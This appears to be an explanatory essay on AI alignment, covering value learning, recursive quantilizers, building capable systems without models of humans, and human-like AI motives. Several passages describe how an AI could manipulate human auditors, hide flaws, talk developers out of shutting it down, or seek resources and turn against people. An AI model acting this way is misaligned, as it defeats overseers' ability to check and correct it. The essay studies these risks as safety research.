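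More recently, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues got better results in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) by training a system on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The system came close to the best possible score on an earlier test with biased behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The town could collect such training data by asking residents to vote as if they wanted the cheapest bridge, then as if they wanted the quietest.

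This method gets round the theorem by adding information that behaviour doesn't contain. Somebody has to know the reward behind each training example. Experimenters know it when they set the task, but nobody can directly observe what a resident wants from a bridge. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Residents who act out an aim in a workshop may choose differently when the decision affects their own street.

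De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer some of a person's values from their other values could reduce the number of questions that people have to answer. For example, De Font-Reaulx expects that a system could easily work out a normal person's attitude to a large catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy so many other things the person values. But the inference assumes that people's values fit together rationally, and it still needs some values that people have already revealed accurately.

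The theorem therefore supports the claim that an AI system depends on people for authority. It doesn't limit the system's competence, since the observer in the theorem can already predict the resident perfectly and might be able to build any bridge she could want. It also doesn't show that the system needs a lot of human input, since a few well-chosen assumptions might be enough.

Those assumptions may partly decide what people's values are. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares two questions. Whether a teapot orbits between Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody ever finds it. Who really won the 1986 football match between Argentina and England is different, because the referee allowed a goal Maradona scored with his hand. Everyone knows what happened, but the answer depends on whether winning means the official result or a result within the rules. Armstrong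 thinks human values are more like the match, so people should ask whether a learning procedure is a good definition of their values. If he is right, a system that chose its own procedure would be deciding something that people should decide.

### The regress of standards

A layered scheme could also try to learn the normative assumptions from people's labels of which past votes were mistakes. But labelling is itself behaviour, so the theorem applies to the labels as well as the votes, and somebody has to supply an assumption about the labellers.

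Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a more general reason to expect this. A blow to the head may change what a person values, but the person hasn't learned anything. Learning means correcting errors, and an error is a departure from some standard. For AlphaZero, a game-playing program, the standard was winning, and it learned through self-play to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps to win. If it had also adjusted its aim of winning, it would have needed a further standard to adjust it by, and that standard would have been its real final goal. So it seems that a system can't learn its final goal, only better ways to reach it.

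Dewey's agent, which assigns probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions, doesn't avoid this. Petersen discusses a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a fixed "value criterion" determines which utility function is correct. Bostrom compares it to an instruction to maximise the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent can learn a great deal about those values, but it never learns whether to maximise them.

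Each layer of a value-learning scheme needs a standard to judge what it learns, and adding a layer to learn that standard introduces another one. If the layers stop, the last standard is untested, and if they go on forever, people still have to choose where the process starts. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Picking out good judgements requires a reliable method, but knowing that a method is reliable requires some good judgements to test it on. People manage despite facing the same problem. An extra layer may still help by reducing the number of things people have to settle directly.

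Jérémy, who reviewed *Learning Normativity* on the Alignment Forum with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, found a problem with each of Demski's ways of handling the regress. Learning what people mean by their feedback restates the problem, because no feedback about their meaning is fully reliable either. A single learner for all levels can use a principle such as simplicity everywhere, but something still has to judge whether it applies the principle well. A level that accepts criticism of itself stops the regress, but the outcome then depends heavily on its starting beliefs, and two systems that examine themselves might reach different conclusions. The reviewers didn't think this refuted Demski, since he was listing open problems.

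The reviewers also questioned Demski's main example, language, which he treats as having a correct use that children approach and a superhuman writer might approach more closely. They replied that journalism and fiction have conflicting standards, and that a writer could surpass people at both without getting closer to any single ideal. If values work the same way, a system needs to know which standard applies as well as how to meet it.

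Petersen thinks final goals can be learned in one useful sense, because a goal can start out vague. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. One could say that he always wanted to be happy and learned what happiness involves. He didn't need a standard above happiness, because he could look for the version of the goal that best fitted his other beliefs and desires. Petersen calls this fit coherence and uses it to decide between versions of a goal.

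Petersen illustrates the difficulty with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented figures, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the weights for research, comfort and culture are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The scores alone don't determine the weights. Petersen argues that some weights are nevertheless better for Raiffa than others, and that Raiffa could find them by checking how they fit with the rest of his life. Raiffa and his wife did something like this when they made a provisional choice and waited a week to see how they slept.

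Petersen says, however, that an agent can't seek coherence for its own sake and must already have some goals to reconcile. He would give a machine several simple goals that together point towards a more complex one. A system that can revise its goals might also drift towards ones that are easy to satisfy, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". For example, a bridge-building system might conclude that the residents had always wanted the bridge it has already built. Its beliefs and goals would then fit together well, and only the residents could tell it that it was wrong.

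The regress argument shows that people must have authority at the start, but not that they must provide new input at every later layer. If their starting values were good enough and the system refined them well, that one contribution might be enough. The argument also doesn't limit how competent the system can become. AlphaZero's play improved enormously during training while its final goal stayed the same.

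### How many other values would fit

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski worried that the base distribution would have to do much of the work, because so many coherent QASs have the wrong values. How much work depends on relative numbers. Let a be the share of the base distribution that consists of capable QASs with the right values. To have a good chance of finding one, the quantilizer needs a fraction q of about a. Suppose that for each such QAS there are k equally probable ones that are just as capable but have disastrous values. The probability of catastrophe in the base distribution is then at least ka, and the limit on risk after selection is at least

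ka / a = k

The rarity of good QASs cancels out, so with k = 20 the limit is above 100 per cent whether they make up one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Adjusting q doesn't help, because a larger q would usually miss the good QASs and a smaller one would weaken the limit further. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent, people would need a base distribution in which disastrous QASs were 100 times rarer than good ones.

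The limit describes the worst case. The actual risk can be lower, because it depends on how many disastrous QASs reach the top fraction. Demski describes the rivals as fitting the human data badly, so a good value function should rank most of them low. If k is 20 and the value function excludes 999 of every 1,000 rivals, about one rival survives for every 50 good QASs, which makes the risk about 2 per cent. But safety then depends on the first value function, which people also supply, and the quantilizer was meant to reduce reliance on that function.

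Others doubt that the number of possible values is good evidence of which ones a system will have. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of such arguments, which is that X is more likely than Y if there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect Ys. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the well-known argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because so many different goals could motivate scheming. The count matters only if the possibilities are about equally likely, and training can make some far more likely than others. For example, far more possible neural networks memorise their training data than learn a general rule from it, yet training regularly produces networks that handle new cases well.

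This objection applies only in part to Demski's argument, because his k compares probabilities under the base distribution. If people sampled programs almost at random, k could be huge. If they used a model trained on a lot of human text and feedback, k might be small. Demski doesn't estimate k for either case. But the human data would be a large part of why k was small, which supports his point about where the system's competence comes from.

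Demski's suggested repair is to consider only QASs close to one that is already good, which would also reduce k. He considers measuring closeness by comparing the answers of two QASs, then those of their successors, then those of their successors' successors, and so on. Each extra generation makes a hidden change of values less likely to go undetected, but makes it much harder to find candidates to test.

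He also suggests that each new QAS might have to halve its predecessor's risk of catastrophe. If the first risk were 1 per cent, the total over any number of layers would stay below 2 per cent. With a constant risk of 1 per cent per layer, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 63 per cent after 100 layers. The lower total depends on each QAS actually halving the risk, and the risk estimates all derive from the first QAS, whose understanding of risk comes from people.

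Demski's argument suggests that human data has to bring the system close to good values and considerable competence before the layers can help much. But it gives no reason to think later layers would need new human data if the first one went well. The repair could also limit how capable the system becomes, because the process must stop when it can't safely find a better QAS, even if much more capable ones exist further away.

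### What the higher layers can learn

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Demski's work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, pressed his question about the higher layers in a long exchange under *Recursive Quantilizers II*. He suggested that five levels might work just as well if people had nothing useful to say at the sixth level and above.

Demski replied that any fixed limit seemed to him part of the problem, because similar faults have appeared at each level and people are tempted each time to go up another. He would rather have a theory that covers all the levels than keep moving up. He compared such a theory to Bayes' rule, which applies to updating on any evidence, although in practice people only use evidence from their senses.

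He conceded, though, that people would have to provide a lot of information about a significant number of levels. For levels beyond their reach, he relied on shared lessons and on predictions of what people would say if they had more working memory. But nobody can check a sixth-level prediction by asking a person, so errors might go unnoticed. The system also needs information about which improvements people would endorse. A resident might welcome a better memory but object to a change that made her care less about the river, even if it made her judgements more consistent.

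Demski suggested that people's reasoning habits are another source of information about higher levels, because people who regularly reason in a certain way probably approve of it. Residents who always ask the price of a bridge before they look at the drawings probably think that price should come first. He added that the system should learn when to distrust this inference, because people also have habits they wouldn't defend, such as believing whoever speaks most confidently. Inferring approval from habit is a normative assumption of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong say people must provide. It could apply at every level, but people also have to show where it fails.

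Shah then put a dilemma to Demski. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, a bad start could lock in a bad interpretation. For example, a system that concluded from its first hundred ratings that residents who mention flooding only want attention might ignore every later warning about floods. But if the order of feedback makes no difference, Shah didn't see how the system's interpretation could consistently improve.

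Demski's answer was to restart training whenever people add feedback. Each round would then use all the feedback, including the newest flood warning, so the order in which residents spoke would not matter. The interpretation would still improve from round to round.

Shah still thought that the first round might lock in a bad interpretation. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and Shah said he would need to write the procedure as code to find the misunderstanding. Restarting answers his point about order, but the system still depends on the first rule for reading feedback, which people choose. Demski also wants that first value function to favour QASs with similar value functions, so that its good features survive later rounds. If the resemblance is too close, later rounds can't improve much on a literal reading. If it is too loose, they might lose the respect for feedback that the restart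 was meant to protect.

Restarts therefore preserve human authority only if people keep paying attention. Somebody has to notice that the system is dismissing flood warnings, add an objection and restart the process. People have to understand the results well enough to object to the right things, although they don't have to judge every selection at every layer.

### Fixing the method as systems improve

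Shah preferred a less ambitious approach. He doubted that anyone would find a method that works at every level of capability, and wanted developers to be able to notice when a method stops working and repair it. One version uses a list of approved situations. In any other situation, the system falls back on a simple policy that people know to be safe. For example, a bridge-design system might design ordinary road bridges itself and refer any bridge over an earthquake fault to engineers. Developers would extend the list as they gained confidence. If the list was too short, the system would be less useful but still safe.

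He also thought a simple training rule could produce a system with a sophisticated understanding of people. OpenAI researchers had trained a language model to summarise text by assuming that people choose better summaries more often, with random errors. Developers could use the same assumption to train a model that interprets instructions sensibly, and that skill could apply at every level without a separate scheme for each.

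Demski objected that this assumption treats the most common choice as the best one. If a confusing price list leads 70 per cent of residents to pick the more expensive bridge when they want the cheaper one, the formula gives the expensive bridge the higher score. He accepted that the rule works well for current systems, but expected a much more capable system to reach badly wrong conclusions about what people value. Shah agreed that any fixed rule would probably fail for a sufficiently powerful system. But he thought one could keep working for systems well beyond human capability, and that people could then use those systems to help design the next generation.

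Shah and Demski disagreed mainly about how long each repair would last. Shah argued that developers could inspect a system's reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to examine later ones, and that any harmful tendency these checks missed would probably have little effect. Demski worried that developers might misjudge how capable the system was. He pointed out that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate many kinds of writer and so had abilities that no single imitation revealed. Safeguards designed for a system five times as capable as a person might fail if it was more capable than that.

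Shah's approach depends on human authority more explicitly than Demski's does, because people decide when a method has failed and when to extend the list. It also limits the system's performance, at least for a time, since the system may not use its full ability in situations that aren't on the list. This limit depends on what people can verify and rises as their tools improve.

Demski's scheme might need such a process before it could begin. He concedes that its first QAS may require a high level of "meta-competence", the ability to judge methods of judging. In that case, human input would have shaped many generations of systems before the first layer existed.

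Demski returned to human correction in his 2024 essay *complete feedback*, where he argues that if a system accepts only some kinds of feedback, people can never rule out every harmful interpretation of that feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, people can only give or withhold reward. A system that aims to build good bridges and one that aims to win approval by any means may predict the same rewards, so rewards alone can't teach the system that the second aim is wrong. Demski therefore wants trainers to be able to correct any part of a system, including its ideas about what feedback is for. He regards this as necessary for safety but not sufficient, because trainers still have to recognise a manipulative interpretation and teach the system to distrust any approval it wins by manipulating them.

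## The case for building competence without models of humans

A system needs to know something about people before it can manipulate them into approving of its work. Demski would correct such a system through feedback. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI instead want more researchers to try building capable systems that know very little about people.

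*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, describes an earlier version of the idea. A behaviorist genie is an AI system whose developers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want after reflection from the procedures they use to judge what they want, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A human model captures only these procedures, so it is vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

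### Auditing a transit plan

Suppose developers ask a very capable system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it in isolation on data about an imaginary city, and then about stranger ones. It returns sensible-looking routes, with supporting figures and arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

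Kumar and Garrabrant think the reason an AI system's plan looks good depends partly on whether the system contains a human model. A system without one probably produces a good-looking rail plan because it understands tracks, tunnels and timetables, whereas a system with one may do so because it understands planners. A bad plan that appeals to planners may also be easier to produce than a good one.

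A system that learns what human auditors overlook can get many more bad plans approved. Suppose two systems each produce 60 good plans in every 100, and auditors approve 90 per cent of the good ones. They also approve 20 per cent of the first system's bad plans, but 90 per cent of the second's, because the second has learned what they overlook.

| | System without a model of the auditors | System with a model of the auditors |
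|---|---|---|
| Good plans that auditors approve | 54 | 54 |
| Bad plans that auditors approve | 8 | 36 |
| Chance that an approved plan is good | 87% | 60% |

The audit is worthless for the second system because a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being good before the audit and the same chance after it is approved.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For two quantities X and Y, the formula is:

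I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the values x and y occur together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over every pair. Suppose half of all auditors trust plans with handsome maps, and the other half trust plans with long tables. A system with no information about its auditor picks maps or tables at random. Each of the four combinations of auditor and plan then has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. A system that always matches its auditor's taste produces only two of the combinations, each with a probability of 1/2, and the mutual information is 1 bit. For a system that matches nine times out of ten, it is about 0.53 bits. An audit is most useful when the mutual information is low, because the system then hasn't shaped its work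 to suit the person checking it.

Leaving out the human model doesn't make an audit completely independent. Developers who reject a flawed plan will change the system and try again, and after enough rounds the only flaws left may be ones they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it less worrying than in-loop optimisation, in which the system searches for plans that its model predicts people would approve, because the in-loop pressure is stronger and acts more often. Developers might reject twenty plans, while the system could compare millions before showing them one.

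### If the developers make a mistake

An ordinary programming error may cause the first very capable system to differ from its intended design. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such errors are more dangerous in a system that knows what people care about. In a toy example, a misplaced minus sign reverses the system's objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them.

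Knowledge of people also helps a faulty system hide its activities, predict which security holes its developers will miss, or talk them out of switching it off. Even a system with accurate values could be at risk if its security is poor. Someone who wanted to control it could threaten the things people value, and the system would have a reason to give in.

Kumar and Garrabrant also mention two more speculative risks. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to increase that risk only slightly.

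They don't regard these arguments as decisive. In 2019 they complained that almost all practical safety research, including iterated amplification and value learning, relied on human models. Research that avoided human models, such as MIRI's, was mostly theoretical. They thought some of the practical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human who gives feedback.

### Separating physics from people

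Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, in a conversation published in August 2021. By that time Garrabrant had a stronger reason for avoiding human models, which was that without them developers would find it easier to check what a system was thinking about.

An AI system planning public transit that can work out that commuters hate changing trains could use the same kind of reasoning to work out that the mayor never reads past page ten, and then put the cost on page eleven. If developers allowed the system to reason about people, they would have to distinguish legitimate reasoning from manipulative reasoning, which Garrabrant saw no hope of doing reliably. If they banned all reasoning about people, they would only have to distinguish it from reasoning about physics, which he thought might be possible after twenty years of work. Shah was much more optimistic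 about overseeing AI systems, but he agreed that it gets harder when the desired behaviour is close to manipulation.

Mutual information isn't a good enough test for enforcing a ban on human models. An AI that designs transit systems and a human engineer must both account for the fact that trains can't take sharp corners at full speed, so their designs will have a lot in common even if the AI has no information about engineers. One listener suggested measuring only the information left after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought the right measure might be something like "logical mutual information", a concept nobody had yet worked out.

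Garrabrant compared the task to making a credit-scoring system that doesn't use race. Developers can check whether a second program can recover applicants' race from the scoring network's last layer, then train the network until the second program can't. He wanted a similar method for thoughts about people, but it would have to work much better.

### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

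Shah began with the view that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people. On his imagined scale from 0 to 10, a system that sells things would score high however its developers trained it, and one that does physics would score low. Iterated amplification could therefore produce a very capable physics system that knew little about humans.

Garrabrant replied that in amplification, people have to provide more than physics. They also have to oversee how the system reaches its answers, and he thought this oversight would contain much of the richness of being human even when the subject matter didn't.

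He could imagine an exception in which people might have a core method of good reasoning that they can use but can't write down as code. If the core isn't specific to people, a system could learn it from them without learning much about them. Garrabrant proposed a test. He thought the best version of amplification should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the humans. The aliens would break a physics problem into parts and check the work. They could do the same for a social problem, asking humans only for facts about social life.

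Garrabrant wasn't sure that people have such a core. One listener also doubted that anyone could pass it on cleanly, because people leave traces of themselves even when they solve equations. For example, someone who checks the easy steps twice and hurries through the last page reveals something about human attention. Garrabrant agreed that these traces would exist in principle, but he hoped a system could achieve a lot before they caused trouble.

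Shah then restated Garrabrant's point in a form they both accepted, at least provisionally. Outcome feedback can be almost independent of humans, but process feedback will contain a lot of information about people, which the system will pick up, unless people have some correct way of judging reasoning that isn't specific to them. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before the conversation.

A simulator that reports whether a bridge design held its load reveals almost nothing about engineers, but an engineer who gives process feedback, commenting on each step of the system's reasoning, reveals far more. "I can't follow this" shows how much she can keep in mind at once, and "nobody would build it that way" shows what she learned at university. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made up the figure. In a sales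 system it might add only 1 per cent, because such a system would already contain so much information about people.

Developers could remove process feedback from amplification and have a program, instead of a human judge, score only the results. Neither Shah nor Garrabrant found that version attractive, because it would defeat most of the purpose of amplification. Human oversight of the reasoning is supposed to make the system trustworthy, but it is also how most of the information about humans enters the system.

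A layered scheme may have trouble gradually leaving human data behind. Recursive quantilization relies on process feedback at every layer, and according to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, some feedback would be difficult or impossible to express without it. When the scheme shares lessons between levels, it also shares the human information in them. For example, if an inspector rejects an argument because she can't follow it, a later system that applies her standard needs some information about what she can follow.

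The same feedback can be used at many levels, so the total amount of human information needn't grow with each layer. That information needn't limit competence either, but adding layers doesn't remove it.

Demski's approach is far from Kumar and Garrabrant's, as his warning against manipulation shows. To apply the warning, a system must recognise manipulation, which requires predicting how people will react to what they see and hear. Demski's scheme would have to teach the system to make these predictions, an ability that Kumar and Garrabrant want to leave out.

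Inspectors could avoid this by rejecting only faults that any competent reasoner would recognise, such as a contradiction or a division by zero. If Garrabrant's core exists, the layers might then pass on good standards but very little information about people. But Demski wants people to be able to object to any part of a system's reasoning for any reason, and many of those reasons will be specific to humans.

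### STEM AI and its uses

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more concrete version of the proposal in 2020, called STEM AI after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure its reasoning stayed within them. Such a model might predict how proteins fold or help cure major diseases. Hubinger thought the economic benefits could easily exceed those of any other kind of advanced AI.

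He didn't think restricting the subject matter would be enough to make the model safe. A model that reasons only about engineering could still design a second model that reasons about other things. He suggested either preventing the model from developing any internal search process, or making sure that every such process optimized only for its immediate step. He hoped both would be easier without human models, because a system that models people, who pursue goals, is more likely to start pursuing goals itself.

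A safe STEM AI might still be hard to use well. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system able to prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom wouldn't obviously lead to a better future, since people would still have to decide what to do with it. Hubinger was particularly concerned that STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. Its discoveries might make dangerous AI easier to build without making AI safer.

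Garrabrant answered that technology might help indirectly. A STEM AI could invent brain scanners and enormous computers, and people could then run Christiano's HCH with accurate copies of a real person instead of a learned approximation. Garrabrant called this a silly plan and offered it only to show that a route from physics to safety could exist. One listener pointed out that a group with overwhelming technology would still have to make advanced AI safe afterwards.

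Avoiding human models also makes it harder for a system to be useful in everyday tasks. In a comment on the 2019 essay, Shah described what people want in bits of information, each of which halves the number of behaviours a system might choose. Twenty bits can pick one transit plan out of about a million. A system that understands people can use many bits, but one that avoids human models can use far fewer and may choose a plan that nobody likes. Shah thought this would limit performance in many areas. He also argued that most safety methods seem able to do without human models only because their designers ask whether the system is safe, not whether it is useful.

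Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people, or other systems without human models, would have to turn each task into a precise problem that doesn't refer to people. For the transit network, planners could specify a maximum cost, a number of seats per hour and an average journey time. They would probably forget something, such as that passengers avoid dark underpasses at night, and the system may then put one at every station. An auditor could still notice the underpasses in the drawings, and a system with no model of auditors would have no reason to disguise them. Human input would therefore move from training to specification and auditing, and people would have to do both well.

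Even a careful specification contains some information about the people who wrote it. A rail network with crowded trains at eight in the morning and platforms a metre above the track is clearly meant for creatures of a certain size who travel to jobs. Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles also contain information about the people who set them. Removing all human information is therefore unrealistic, but it still makes sense to keep the amount low, since details like platform height would be very little help to a system in deceiving a mayor.

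Competition may be a greater obstacle than leakage. Shah thought developers would accept the loss of performance only if governments and companies coordinated very closely, or if one developer was so far ahead that it could hold back without losing its lead. He also expected developers to adopt human feedback whether or not safety researchers encouraged it, because it is much easier than writing a reward function by hand, and language model developers did adopt it.

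Garrabrant's hope depends on developers being able to build a general STEM system, on its being safer than the alternatives, and on its being useful enough to matter. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three. He accepted that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had shown that AI could do some scientific work this way, but he would bet against the approach producing a system that reasons well about science in general. He thought amplification was more than a hundred times as likely as Garrabrant's approach to succeed as a complete plan. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant didn't think his approach was likely to work either, but he thought it was likely enough to deserve much more attention.

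### Learning to reason without people

A system that doesn't learn reasoning from people has to develop it another way, perhaps through a long process of trial and error like evolution. Shah thought this would be far harder than learning from humans. The system's reasoning might also be hard to understand, because nobody would have given it feedback on that reasoning. For example, it might design an excellent transit network by a method that no engineer could follow.

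Garrabrant agreed that this danger was real but thought it was different in kind from the danger of human models. Trial and error may produce strange reasoning, while human guidance may produce familiar reasoning in which manipulation is hard to spot. He wasn't sure which was worse, and wanted researchers to study both because either might be easier to fix. He also suggested that developers could shorten the search by building in some principles of good decision-making, which could come from people's ideas about how an ideal reasoner would decide. He thought this might be about as useful as copying how people actually decide. Shah expected people's actual reasoning to be more useful, but he wasn't confident.

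Ignorance of people may also be temporary. Shah thought a STEM system might be safer if it was only somewhat more capable than humans, because it would have to understand people before it could deceive them. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level. Such a system might seek more resources for its work, study the world outside its training problems, and discover that people control those resources. It could then quickly learn about people and turn against them. By contrast, he hoped amplification would produce a system that was actually trying to help, however capable it became.

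Another listener thought the system might not need to learn about humans to find a way to attack whoever was running it, because understanding agents in general might be enough. Garrabrant agreed that this kind of reasoning was frightening, though less so than reasoning about humans. He feared that no system could do very powerful work without general reasoning about agents, in which case many safety plans would fail. He didn't want anyone to scale up STEM AI forever, and said people would eventually have to bring human values into the future another way.

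### Whether resemblance to people makes a system safer

The opposite approach is to make AI systems more like people. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then AI systems that resemble them closely enough probably can too. If humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. These systems would need good social motives like those of humans, and nobody yet knows how to write code that produces them.

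Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, takes a more qualified view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange drives. They expect a superintelligent system with such drives to take over the world and make it worthless to humans.

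Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but he sees human text as a reason for some optimism. A model trained on it learns early on what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so later training can build on those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Developers who wanted a STEM AI to be honest would face a similar difficulty, since a model that had only worked on physics problems might have no concept of honesty to strengthen. Carlsmith acknowledges, though, that a model may understand a concept without caring about it.

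Carlsmith also denies that a safe system has to closely resemble a person. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, such as labelling a subtly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, yet they can be reliable enough for ordinary use. He argues that an AI system with odd motives could likewise be safe if it refused dangerous actions in the situations it actually met. He wants the refusals to apply to the actions themselves, so the system wouldn't take an action that involves resisting shutdown, for example, even if taking it would lead to fewer such actions later.

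This partly helps the case for systems without human models, because a STEM AI could learn some of the refusals. It could recognise an attempt to copy itself to another computer without knowing anything about people. It would have more trouble following a rule against deceiving people, so the safeguard would have to be that it knows too little about them to deceive them well. Carlsmith adds that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. He thinks relying on strange systems that are smarter than humans might work, but considers it extremely dangerous.

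Resemblance to people has its own dangers. In December 2025, Carlsmith described today's assistants as characters that training draws out of human text. When researchers trained models to write bad code, the models began to behave badly in other ways, as if they had inferred what sort of person would write such code. Developers may also need to shut down or retrain a system, and a human-like character might react to either as a person would.

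In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that AI systems' resemblance to humans matters most when they apply human concepts to cases nobody has considered, which they will often have to do. He thinks all rational beings may tend to converge on similar methods in science and mathematics, but the way people extend ethical concepts may be peculiar to humans, so training an AI system in ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture. If he is right, Garrabrant's human-independent core of reasoning is more plausible for designing a railway tunnel than for deciding whose neighbourhood the railway should cut through.

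Carlsmith thinks many ethical questions can wait. Developers could first build systems that follow instructions and avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about their motives, since it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that these are wrong. Those systems could then help with the harder questions. Manipulation is more urgent, because people will rely on very capable AI advisers while still working on alignment. Such an adviser may find forms of persuasion that nobody has had to judge, and it would need to classify them much as people would if they understood them.

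An AI system that plans transit and returns only routes and timetables has few ways to manipulate anyone. If the city council also wants to question it about the plan, the system has to learn how people understand explanations, and the council can no longer rely on the system's ignorance of people to protect against manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model humans very well or not at all, and to make that choice early in the design.

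## How far a system can exceed the people whose behaviour it learned

A system that learns bridge design from engineers' drawings can outdo most of those engineers without any new ideas, because it can produce many designs and keep the best. A quantilizer does this, and simple mathematics gives the limit on how far it can go. Demski expects his layers to go much further, which would require some step that adds designs the engineers would never have drawn.

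### What selection can do

Suppose half of the engineers' designs would carry the required load, and a value function correctly identifies which ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 then selects only designs that hold, so it succeeds every time, even though the engineers might have drawn any of the bridges it proposes.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a quantilizer Q with base distribution D, it is the average of log₂[Q(a)/D(a)] over the outputs that the quantilizer produces. Each output that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so if no output straddles the cut:

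KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a) / D(a)] = log₂(1/q)

For q = 0.1, this is 3.3 bits, which is about the same effect as fixing three of the coin tosses that generate a design. No design becomes more than ten times as likely, and a design with zero probability stays at zero.

A second round with the same value function, starting from the first round's output, keeps the top tenth of the top tenth. If each round keeps the top fraction q, then k rounds keep the top q^k of the original distribution, the same as a single round at q^k. The table shows six rounds at q = 0.1, assuming that design quality follows a bell curve and that one design in a million is catastrophic.

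| Rounds | Share of base distribution kept | KL divergence from base | Lowest quality kept, in standard deviations above average | Upper limit on risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.28 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.33 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 3.72 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 4.26 | 1 in 10 |
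| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 4.75 | 100% |

The first round raises the minimum quality by 1.28 standard deviations and the sixth by only 0.49, but every round multiplies the limit on risk by ten. After six rounds the limit gives no protection, although the real risk may be much lower.

Six rounds of selection find the sort of design that engineers would draw once in a million attempts, which could easily be better than anything in their archive. But selection can only pick the best of what the base distribution already contains, and a million drawings by engineers of 1750 would probably not have included a prestressed concrete bridge.

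### What retraining adds

In Demski's scheme the base distribution changes from round to round, and a distribution proposed by a QAS may include QASs that the human-supplied distribution left out. Distillation can also add something new, because neural networks generalise from their examples. A model trained on the lightest arches and the lightest girder bridges, for example, may produce a hybrid that appeared in neither group. *Recursive Quantilizers II* doesn't use distillation for this purpose, and a perfect distillation in its scheme would add nothing.

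With a language model, nothing starts at exactly zero anyway. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, such a model gives every finite text that its rules permit some positive probability, although many correct solutions are so unlikely that nobody would ever see one. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

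If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on each attempt, a thousand attempts have a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a success. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce one. In practice the model has gained an ability, even though its chance of success was never zero.

The quantilizer's bound on catastrophic risk doesn't cover probability that retraining has moved to other outputs. If the quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is at most one in 100,000 and retraining moves a share ε of the probability to other outputs, the retrained model's risk is at most one in 100,000 plus ε. This is still a guarantee if developers can show that ε is tiny. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in 100,000, they would need a way to recognise the new outputs and about 300,000 samples containing none of them. If a model passed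 this test, retraining would have added almost nothing to what the quantilizer already did.

It is therefore roughly true that the step that lets a system exceed the people it learned from also removes the guarantee that its outputs are safe. The new outputs may be perfectly safe, but the reason to believe so has to come from something other than the base distribution.

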